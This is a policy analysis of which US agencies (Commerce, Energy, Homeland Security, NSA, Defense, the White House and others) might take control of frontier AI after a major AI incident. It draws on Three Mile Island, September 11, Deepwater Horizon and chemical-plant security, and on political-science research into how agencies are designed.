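# Which US Agencies Would Take Control of Frontier AI After a Major AI Incident

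## The candidate agencies and the powers at stake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No federal law puts any one US agency in charge of them. The Commerce Department tests the models and controls their export, the National Security Agency (NSA) judges how well they can hack, and the Department of Homeland Security defends the networks they might attack. Since October 2026, a White House task force has had the job of coordinating the other agencies. Disasters tend to change such arrangements. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, for example, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If an AI system caused a disaster in January 2027, which office would be in charge of frontier AI in January 2028, and what could its officials make a company do?

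### What taking control means

From here on, a shock means an AI-related disaster or scare serious enough that the President or Congress changes who holds power over AI. The definition depends on the political response rather than the size of the damage, so it covers a case where a model hurts nobody but frightens the White House into reassigning powers, and excludes a deadly accident that leaves every agency's powers unchanged. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, described the trigger about as broadly in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*: "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked, or some people get hurt."

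An agency absorbs a function when it gains that function by law, by presidential order or in practice, whether the function is new or another agency held it before. For example, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the NSA director the new job of deciding whether an AI model's hacking ability is advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Absorption in practice is harder to spot. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned in October to move three senior officials from Commerce's testing center to the White House. If their work moves with them, the White House will have absorbed some of it, even if the formal organization doesn't change.

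The incumbent is the agency already responsible for a technology when the shock came. For nuclear reactors in 1979, that was plainly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is Commerce, because its testing center is officially industry's main point of contact in the government. But Commerce is a weak incumbent, because as of July 2026 no statute set out the center's duties, and neither the companies nor other agencies were legally required to act on its findings.

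Control comes in five forms, from weakest to strongest: testing models, setting standards and audits, approving releases, ordering a halt, and directing or running development.

Commerce's center tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download in June 2026, but it had no authority to do more than measure what the model could do. Standards and audits apply to a company's internal practices. Six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so they are a weak form of this power. A binding version would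 let an official punish a firm that failed its audit.

The next two powers, to approve releases and to halt them, both appeared in the same dispute in June 2026, with the halt first. Shortly after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that any foreign person would need a license to use them. The models went offline, so the letter was in effect a halt, though its legal form was a licensing demand. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law. Later that month Lutnick sent a second letter approving the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The difference between the two powers matters for what might remain after a shock. A power to approve releases is an ongoing requirement for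 every new model and needs staff who can decide on each one in reasonable time, whereas an official can order a single halt in an afternoon with very little staff.

No US official has yet directed or run development at a frontier AI company. The usual historical model is the Manhattan Project, in which the government built the atomic bomb itself. The closest thing in AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in 2025 and gave to the Energy Department. Under it, government laboratories are to train scientific AI models on federal data and supercomputers. In the order, available on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page, Trump describes a race for global technology dominance in AI. The project makes the government an AI developer alongside the companies, but it is not a takeover because it does not affect their ownership or plans.

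Much of the apparent disagreement about which agency would take control after a disaster arises because people don't say what form of control they mean. A prediction that Commerce would take control may refer to audits, and a prediction that the Pentagon would may refer to a wartime project, so both could be right.

### The five main candidates

The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and trade. Lutnick was still its secretary in December 2026 and is scheduled to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). The department's two AI arms have so little in common that it makes sense to treat them almost as separate candidates.

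One arm is the testing center, which has had three names. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus more toward the commercial potential of AI while keeping its work on safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page explains, and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). From here on, CAISSI refers to the center, whatever its name at the time.

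CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory with no tradition of enforcement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors. Its leadership has been unstable. The White House removed director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been in the NIST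 job for only a few weeks.

Commerce's other arm is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls under Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler. BIS decides which technologies need a license to be exported or shared with foreigners. It can also use an is-informed letter to tell a single company that it needs a license for a named export, without first publishing a rule. Its staff do not specialize in evaluating AI models, but BIS is the only office that has stopped a frontier model already on the market.

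The Energy Department, headed by a cabinet secretary, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and runs its national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. For AI work, it has supercomputers, the Genesis Mission, supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and long experience keeping dangerous science secret. Under a national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5, 2026, the energy secretary shares responsibility for helping industry secure data centers and advanced AI. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI into the department. The department has had no part in deciding whether a commercial model may go on sale.

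Homeland Security, under Secretary Markwayne Mullin, handles borders, disasters and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Its AI role falls mainly to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies. Trump's June order also told CISA to get AI-based defenses to state and local governments and to small operators like rural hospitals and community banks. None of this gives the department power over the companies that make the models. It has a natural case for new powers after a crisis because it handles the first hours, though Congress need not accept that case. When a reported telecommunications failure grounded flights nationwide on November 13, 2026, Mullin briefed reporters at the White House. The cause was still unknown, and when asked whether it might be AI, he would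 not rule anything out, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Defense Department, but its AI role is distinct enough to make it a separate candidate. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold after consulting CISA and White House officials. Developers may then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section of the order rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory license or preclearance.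 The NSA can therefore designate a model, but the licensing power belongs to Commerce, which demanded a license from Anthropic less than three weeks after Trump signed the order.

The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is mainly a customer. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Its most prominent official on AI is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The department's large contracts give it leverage over suppliers, and it has run enormous technical projects in secret, which would matter a lot if the shock came from a foreign power. But officials whose main aim is to get the newest models to soldiers would be poorly placed to judge whether to hold those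 models back.

### The rivals that 2026 brought forward

A list of candidate agencies drawn up in 2025 would probably have left out the Treasury, which manages the government's finances and oversees the banking system. In the June order, Trump put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI uncovers and named it first among the agencies designing the voluntary arrangements for covered frontier models. The order came without money, since the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also contains no reason for choosing the Treasury. The most likely explanation is that its secretary, Scott Bessent, was already among the officials deciding how to respond to Anthropic's models.

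The director of national intelligence coordinates the country's spy agencies and does not normally deal with American software firms. But in October 2026 Trump chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. It is hard to tell how much of that authority belongs to the office and how much to Clayton personally. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that reviews of Clayton's work as chair were mostly positive in Washington, which suggests that a less trusted successor might not inherit the role.

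The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, alongside Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gold reported that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That makes Ferguson's role important, because he is the one task force leader whose agency has general powers over how private companies treat the public.

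The last candidate is the White House itself. The task force reports to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In the spring, Lutnick invited two other White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI. White House staff can take over almost any decision they care about, but they generally need an agency to carry it out, because the laws that bind companies give power to departments and commissions.

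### Law, skill and the President's ear

An agency may be well placed to take control in three ways. It may have the legal power to issue orders that a company must obey, staff with the technical skill to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, or a head the President listens to. An agency with one of these advantages may lack the others, and in June 2026 they were split among different agencies.

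Commerce held the legal power. Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions on Anthropic and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Much of the expertise was at CAISI, a small office whose staff included Paul Christiano, formerly head of model alignment at OpenAI. Its director, Fall, was reportedly briefed on the models' abilities, and the center seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Yet Transformer concluded that those tests had little effect on the outcome. Influence lay with people around the President, including Wiles, Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

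This last part is the least certain. Anyone can check Lutnick's letters and Kessler's testimony, but accounts of who persuaded whom come from participants with reasons to exaggerate or play down their own roles. The basic split between testing and deciding does not depend on those accounts. Even though CAISSI belongs to the department that issued the order, its testers did not make the decision.

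The three advantages also last for different lengths of time. Access to the President ends with a resignation or an election, and Sacks had already left the adviser's post by the summer. Skilled staff can also leave. A statutory power lasts until Congress or a court removes it, which is a reason to expect legal authority to matter more a year after a shock than in the first week.

### The evidence

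The evidence on who would gain power is all indirect. Past disasters show what presidents and Congress did, but there are only a few good cases, and none involved AI. Research on agency design explains why politicians build agencies as they do, but it identifies general tendencies that may not hold in a particular crisis. Statutes establish what an official could order immediately, but not what powers Congress would add by the following year. Budgets and staff lists are good evidence of who could do the work at once, but weaker evidence about later, since funding can shift quickly after a catastrophe. The events of 2026 are the closest comparison, but they show one President's habits during a scare without mass casualties. Bills and expert proposals reveal preferences that people formed in calmer conditions, and most bills fail. Emergency plans identify who would handle the initial response,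 but someone else may be in charge a year later. Simulated crises can expose confusion over roles before a real emergency, but the players know that they won't be held to their choices.

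## Who gained authority after Three Mile Island, September 11 and Deepwater Horizon

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 each led the federal government to reassign authority in the field where the failure occurred. For each case, this section identifies who held authority beforehand and what they lost, who gained authority, through what legal instrument, how soon, with whose staff, and answering to whom. In all three cases, the arrangement in place after one year differed from the one the government eventually settled on.

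### Three Mile Island

A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body led by five commissioners, already licensed and inspected civilian reactors. It kept all of those powers after the accident, despite criticism from investigators.

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter (1979), in *Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission*, named John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. Kemeny's panel proposed replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also criticized the NRC. According to GAO's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the NRC had been complacent throughout its first five years.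 Its commissioners had set no measurable goals and had never clearly defined their own role or that of their top staff official. GAO also said that if Congress and the President kept the commission, they should strengthen its chairman.

Carter chose the milder remedy and sent Congress a reorganization plan on March 27, 1980, 365 days after the accident. At the time, a president could reorganize agencies this way unless Congress objected. The House rejected a resolution of disapproval on May 30, and the plan met the last legal requirement on June 12.

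The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) left policy, rulemaking and the power to decide cases to the commissioners as a group, and gave nearly everything else to the chairman, including control of an emergency at any particular plant. The chairman alone could now declare the emergency, issue orders to the plant and advise the public, but had to give the other commissioners a full report afterwards. Carter told Congress that the public would be able to hold one individual accountable. The plan also let any employee who thought the agency was neglecting a critical safety problem go straight to the commissioners. Before it took effect, Carter (1980) amended it to give the commissioners more say over senior appointments. This division of powers between the chairman and the commissioners was still in the commission's rules in January 2025, according to FindLaw's copy.

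The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did lose one function, emergency planning for the area outside a plant. When the reactor failed, the government was already merging three civil defense and disaster offices into a new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Facilities*, a GAO review from that period posted on LegiStorm, assumed that the NRC would keep helping states plan for reactor accidents unless FEMA took over. The President's Commission, led by Kemeny, then recommended that FEMA approve a state's emergency plan before any new plant there could get an operating license.

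On December 7, 1979, 254 days after the accident, Carter put FEMA in charge of all off-site emergency work by presidential direction, without a new law. He also promised the NRC a new chairman from outside the agency. FEMA's new authority was narrow. According to FEMA, its program covers only what state and local governments do beyond the plant. The NRC still decided whether a reactor could run.

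Industry moved faster than either agency. On June 28, 1979, 92 days after the accident, four trade groups announced a national institute to set what they called "benchmarks for excellence" in nuclear power, according to Mattson (1979), *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, a memo to the commissioners. This became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private inspectorate funded by the utilities and accountable to them. Its leaders later told the NRC that they had seen the need for it within weeks of the accident. They hired a retired admiral, E. P. Wilkinson, to run it. The institute had no legal power, but it took on much of the work of setting standards and auditing. AI companies voluntarily offered the White House this kind of control in 2026.

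### September 11

Several agencies shared responsibility for preventing the September 11 attacks, and they fared very differently afterwards.

Airport screening was the first job to change hands after September 11. Airlines had hired contractors to screen passengers, under rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set and enforced. Sixty-nine days after the attacks, on November 19, 2001, President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, in which Congress gave the job to a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The act required federal employees to take over the checkpoints within a year, so the TSA hired tens of thousands of people.

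Congress put the TSA in the Transportation Department, which also housed the FAA, and the TSA moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The government took the strongest form of control by running airport screening itself. It could do so quickly because recruits can learn to screen bags in weeks, whereas learning to build frontier AI takes much longer.

The White House had moved even sooner. On October 8, 2001, 27 days after the attacks, Bush created an Office of Homeland Security under Tom Ridge, the former governor of Pennsylvania. His executive order, number 13228, appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Compilation of Homeland Security Related Executive Orders* (2010). Ridge's office could coordinate agencies but had no authority of its own over private companies. In that respect it resembled the Super Intelligence Force of 2026.

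A department replaced the office. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002, 440 days after the attacks, and most of the agencies moved into the new department the following March. GAO estimated in January 2003 that the department had to combine 22 agencies and 170,000 employees, working in fields from border security to biological research. Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security* puts the workforce at about 200,000 and traces the agencies and offices to 12 departments. The agencies included the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and FEMA.

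When FEMA moved into the Department of Homeland Security, its nuclear work moved too. The House committee's compilation lists a 1988 order on planning around nuclear plants under a revised title that names Homeland Security as the agency that assists. FEMA had taken on this work after Three Mile Island, and the work changed departments because of September 11, although nobody had found fault with how FEMA was doing it.

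The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security was slow to work. GAO put the department on its list of high-risk programs at the start and still listed its management there in 2021, when the department had met three of the five conditions for removal.

The FBI and the CIA, which had the most direct responsibility for finding the hijackers before the attacks, kept their staff and operations when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. The FBI stayed in the Justice Department and remained the lead agency for responding to terrorist attacks. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act became law in December 2004, 1,193 days after the attacks, and created a director of national intelligence. The CIA's director no longer headed the whole intelligence community, but the CIA went on running its own spies. The new director could coordinate the agencies and shape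 their budgets, but could not take over their operations.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. The regulator at the time was the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department bureau that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and enforced the safety rules. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar thought these missions conflicted, and the department later said the spill had exposed this and other weaknesses in federal regulation of offshore energy.

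Salazar could split the bureau without Congress because no statute had created it. According to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, then-Secretary James Watt created it by secretarial order in 1982. On May 19, 2010, 29 days after the explosion, Salazar signed Order 3299, relying on a 1950 plan that lets the secretary move functions within the department.

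In its final form, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011) divided the Minerals Management Service into three bodies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and planning. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement got the power to inspect rigs, summon witnesses, levy penalties and suspend or cancel drilling. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalty collection. The service's staff, money and property moved with its functions.

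Carrying out the order took much longer than signing it. The revenue office opened on October 1, 2010, but leasing and safety stayed together in a renamed bureau, BOEMRE, for another year, according to the bureau. They were separated on October 1, 2011, 529 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

The separation of leasing from safety was also limited. Snow (2010) reported in *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring* that both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary, Wilma Lewis, while the revenue office answered to a different one. An official who thought a safety inspector was holding up a valuable lease could find someone responsible for both bureaus just one level up. The order also gave the safety bureau no new power over oil companies, since the old service could already fine them and suspend their work. The department tightened its drilling rules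 in a separate effort.

The split between leasing and safety lasted less than fifteen years, until the Interior Department reunited the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration on July 10, 2026. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* explains that the bureaus had duplicate leadership and computer systems, and that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to the companies' operational failures. The stricter safety rules stay in force, and the revenue office remains separate to avoid a conflict of interest. The offshore industry approved of the merger. Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals* reports that the National Ocean Industries Association complained that having two agencies had led to "inconsistencies and delays".

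One secretary made the change by order, and another reversed it the same way. How easily it was reversed matters more here than whether the department is right about the causes.

### Chemical plants: a test case

September 11 also raised the question of who should protect chemical plants from terrorists. The hijackers had not attacked one, so officials were responding to a possible future attack. The case is therefore a useful check on the other three, in which a visible failure largely determined which agencies came under scrutiny.

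The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already regulated the risk of chemical accidents. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed laws to prevent accidental chemical releases. The last of these, a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, required about 15,000 American facilities to plan for accidents under EPA supervision. EPA therefore already knew where the dangerous plants were. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) cites EPA's estimate that a worst-case release at any of 123 plants could put more than a million people at risk.

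EPA's lawyers thought that the 1990 law might also cover terrorism. It requires plant owners to prevent accidental releases, which it defines as "unanticipated" emissions, and an owner presumably does not anticipate a bombing. But an attack is not an accident in the ordinary sense. The law also ties the owners' general duty to a similar duty in workplace safety law, which the Labor Department did not think covered terrorism. GAO considered EPA's reading reasonable but open to challenge. EPA feared losing in court, and in October 2002 its administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would not apply the law to terrorism. In June 2026, by contrast, Commerce stretched export control law to cover Anthropic's models.

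For a while, companies regulated themselves. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, required its members to assess their plants' security, but those members owned or operated only about 7 percent of the facilities that EPA covered. Both Whitman and the homeland security secretary said voluntary efforts were not enough.

On December 17, 2003, more than two years after the September 11 attacks, Bush transferred EPA's role in chemical security to Homeland Security, except for drinking water and water treatment plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* says Bush had never wanted EPA to have a large part in fighting terrorism. The transfer gave Homeland Security the lead, but no power to make a plant do anything. In October 2006, more than five years after the attacks, Congress used a section of a spending bill to let the department set security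 standards, inspect high-risk plants, fine violators $25,000 and shut down repeat offenders.

Congress granted these powers for only three years, then kept extending them. In the spring of 2014, for example, they were due to expire that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but the Senate left for its summer break without acting, and the powers lapsed. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that a single senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, had blocked a quick vote. Paul argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. The second complaint had some basis, since GAO had found overlapping requirements in six of eight other federal programs. The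 Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that after the lapse, companies were no longer required to keep their fences, guards and cameras, though they could do so voluntarily.

The function did not return to EPA or pass to any other agency. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that the program had covered about 3,200 high-risk plants and was checking roughly 500,000 people against the terrorist watchlist when it ended. Those checks had cost around $500,000 a year. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still leads federal work on chemical security, but its staff available for that work fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended offering companies voluntary checks on their employees, but CISA did not agree.

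### The cases side by side

| Shock | Incumbent | Who gained, and what | Instrument | Days after the event | Staff | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Each utility | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: private inspections | Industry agreement | 92 (announcement) | New private organization | Member utilities |
| Three Mile Island | NRC | FEMA: planning outside plants | Presidential direction | 254 | New program inside FEMA | President; homeland security secretary since 2003 |
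| Three Mile Island | NRC commissioners | NRC chairman: management and emergencies | Reorganization plan | 365 (sent to Congress) | Existing NRC staff | The commission |
| September 11 | Airlines, under FAA rules | TSA: airport screening | Act of Congress | 69 | Tens of thousands of new hires | Transportation secretary; homeland security secretary since 2003 |
| September 11 | Agencies in 12 departments | Department of Homeland Security: borders, disasters, transport security | Act of Congress | 440 | About 170,000 transfers | President |
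| September 11 | CIA director | Director of national intelligence: coordination | Act of Congress | 1,193 | New office; agencies kept their staff | President |
| Deepwater Horizon | Minerals Management Service | Separate leasing, safety and revenue bodies | Secretarial order | 29 (signing), 529 (completion) | Transfers from the old service | Two assistant secretaries of the interior |
| September 11 (chemical plants) | EPA | Department of Homeland Security: plant security | Presidential directive, then act of Congress | 827 (lead role), 1,849 (power to regulate) | Roughly 100 inspectors in 2023 | President and Congress, which let the power lapse |

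If an AI disaster happened in January 2027, these precedents suggest that the arrangements in January 2028 would most likely still be provisional, with the existing agency doing much of its old work while Congress or the White House argued over a bigger change. On the first anniversary of Three Mile Island, Carter's plan had been before Congress for one day. On September 11, 2002, the Department of Homeland Security was still a bill, and Ridge was coordinating agencies from the White House. In April 2011, a year after Deepwater Horizon, a single bureau was still both leasing the seabed and policing it. The main exception is the TSA, which Congress created when nearly everyone in Washington agreed on the problem.

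### Four patterns

People often use four generalizations about earlier disasters to predict what would happen after an AI disaster, but none of the generalizations fits all four cases.

Authority stayed in or near the incumbent agency's department after Deepwater Horizon, when nothing left Interior, and mostly did so after Three Mile Island, when the NRC lost only offsite emergency planning. After September 11, the new TSA was in the Department of Transportation for about 16 months before moving to Homeland Security. The pattern did not hold for the other agencies that Congress moved into Homeland Security or for chemical plants.

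Much of the difference comes from the legal instrument used. A cabinet secretary can rearrange only what the department already has, so a change made within 29 days will almost certainly stay inside that department. A president can move duties between departments, as Carter and Bush did, but in these cases neither gave an agency new power over private companies that way. Every such power came from an act of Congress, passed anywhere from 69 days to more than five years after the incident. Commerce is therefore more likely to keep control of AI in the first few months after an incident than in later years, when Congress has had time to act.

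Of the three incidents, only Deepwater Horizon is a good example of the government separating the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation. Congress had already done this for nuclear power before Three Mile Island, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and created the NRC. The TSA's creation removed a different conflict, between airlines' interest in cheap, quick checkpoints and passengers' interest in thorough ones. Even after Deepwater Horizon, the only separation that survived at the Interior Department was between royalty collection and regulation.

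The Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote American business, so it would face calls for a similar split after an AI disaster. The Interior case suggests that a split made by order could disappear when memory of the disaster fades or a new administration arrives. Congress would have to write the split into law to make it harder to undo.

**Staff come mostly by transfer.** Homeland Security drew its 170,000 people from existing agencies, Interior divided up the workers it had, and the NRC kept its own staff under a more powerful chairman. FEMA began as a merger of older offices. The TSA was an exception and hired on a huge scale. Transfers let a new agency open quickly, but only if the government already employs people who can do the work. It had many nuclear regulators, border guards and offshore inspectors, but it has few employees who can evaluate a frontier AI model, so an agency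 that took on this work might have to borrow people from companies or national laboratories.

**Security shocks favor security agencies.** Chemical plants offer the best evidence. Congress gave EPA new powers over American plants after an industrial accident in Bhopal. Bush and Congress then made Homeland Security responsible for security at many of the same plants after September 11. EPA knew more about the chemicals, but the feared cause of a release had changed from an accident to an attack. If the same logic applied to AI, a model that failed by accident could end up under a different agency than an identical model that a foreign spy service had used in an attack.

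EPA had declined to use the power it may have had, and Homeland Security gained authority as much for that reason as by prevailing over EPA. Much of the new authority after September 11 went to organizations created after the attacks. The FBI and CIA kept the authority they had, but the CIA's director lost a role in 2004.

### What four cases can prove

These cases are famous because Washington reorganized afterwards, so they are a poor guide to how often it does. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and injured more than a thousand, but no new department followed. A list of all serious accidents and attacks would include many more like it. We can learn something from these cases about where power goes once leaders have decided to move it, but not about how likely that decision is.

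The four cases come from only three events, because oversight of chemical plants shifted as a result of September 11. The pattern for security shocks therefore rests on one event and one president. Bush's preferences, a Congress eager to act and the high number of deaths all pushed in the same direction, and this record doesn't show which of them mattered most.

The incumbents that did best started with strong legal powers. The NRC could license a reactor or shut one down before the accident, and the Minerals Management Service could suspend drilling before the spill. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, has no such powers. Of the four incumbents, it most resembles EPA in 2002, which had the technical knowledge but an uncertain legal claim, faced an industry that was mostly promising to police itself, and later lost the function.

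## What research on agency design predicts

Researchers have tried to look beyond a handful of famous disasters by comparing hundreds of agencies and by reconstructing the bargaining behind a few important ones. None of the main studies is about AI, but each supports a testable prediction about what would happen after a major AI incident.

### Who designs the agency

In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), the political scientist David Lewis argued that politicians often try to lock in their policies by insulating agencies from presidential control. For example, Congress can put a board in charge of an agency instead of one person, or place the agency outside the cabinet departments.

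Lewis (2018) later restated the theory in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*. Members of Congress want more insulation the more they disagree with the president, and they consider future presidents as well as the current one. But when Congress can't agree on a design, the president's preferred design is more likely to win. Lewis tested this on agencies from 1946 to 1997, using divided government as a proxy for disagreement and the size of the House majority as a proxy for Congress's ability to act. Divided government did make insulation more likely, but only when the majority was large, usually between 57 and 63 percent of the House.

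*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis 2002) compared 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 and found that presidents and their appointees set up more than half of them without legislation. Nearly half of the agencies that presidents created by executive order were in the Executive Office of the President, compared with a tenth of those that Congress created by law. None of the executive-order agencies had leaders with fixed terms, while nearly a third of Congress's did. The executive-order agencies were also smaller and lasted 8.8 years on average, compared with 17.6 for Congress's. Those averages count years only up to 1997, when many agencies were still running, so they are useful only for comparing the two groups. Presidents acted alone more often in wartime and when members of Congress were ideologically far apart.

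This suggests that a president who responded to an AI shock without Congress would put the new powers in the White House or a cabinet department, under someone the president could fire. The prediction would be wrong if the president set up a board with members of both parties, or gave its head a fixed term. The record so far fits the prediction. Bush put Ridge's homeland security office in the White House in 2001. According to the Wilson Center, his budget director, Mitch Daniels, warned that if Ridge had to answer to Congress, "a committee of 535 people" would run the war on terrorism. Trump did much the same as Bush with the Super Intelligence Force in 2026.

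Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order, and like Ridge's office, it had little power over companies. It could investigate racial discrimination in the defense industries but could not prosecute anyone. Still, a president's improvised office can become permanent. Howell and Lewis describe how Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order over Republican objections. By the time Congress considered a law to establish it, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and Congress had little choice but to keep funding it. An AI office that had been testing models for a year after a major incident would have a similar advantage over agencies that had only been proposed in bills.

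The evidence is weaker for the half of the theory that concerns Congress. Corrigan and Revesz (2017), in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, examined 68 agencies that Congress created by statute between 1887 and 2015 and found only weak support for a link between divided government and insulation. In reply, Lewis conceded that he had treated fixed terms as equivalent to protection from being fired and had published his estimates without showing their uncertainty. Once he added the uncertainty, he could not rule out, for four of his five measures, that divided government had no effect.

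He also objected, with good reason, that his critics' sample left out bureaus inside larger departments and most bodies that presidents or secretaries had set up, so 53 of its 68 agencies were insulated in some way. CAISSI, a center inside a laboratory inside a department, is the kind of body the sample left out. Even in his critics' data, when the president's opponents held the Senate, raising their majority from 50 to 60 percent roughly doubled the chance that a new agency would be insulated.

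This research predicts that a Congress that distrusts the president would insulate AI oversight from presidential control only if the president's opponents held about 60 percent of both chambers. Lewis's results are mixed when each party holds one chamber. In 2002, when the opposition held only the Senate, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security under a secretary the president could fire.

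The Supreme Court has since removed the protection from dismissal that lawyers regard as the core of agency independence. On June 29, 2026, it overturned a 91-year-old precedent by six votes to three and upheld Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress may no longer protect the members of a multi-member agency from dismissal if the agency exercises executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. A commission that could halt the release of an AI model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. Congress could perhaps still give the commission its own lawyers or funding outside the annual budget, both of which Lewis counts as insulation, but it could not stop a president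 from firing commissioners who refused to approve a favored company's model.

### Whether existing agencies would let a rival grow

Lewis treats agency design mainly as a contest between Congress and the president. Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (2000) gives existing departments a much larger role. It traces the 1940s origins of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the military services), and the National Security Council (the president's forum for foreign and defense policy).

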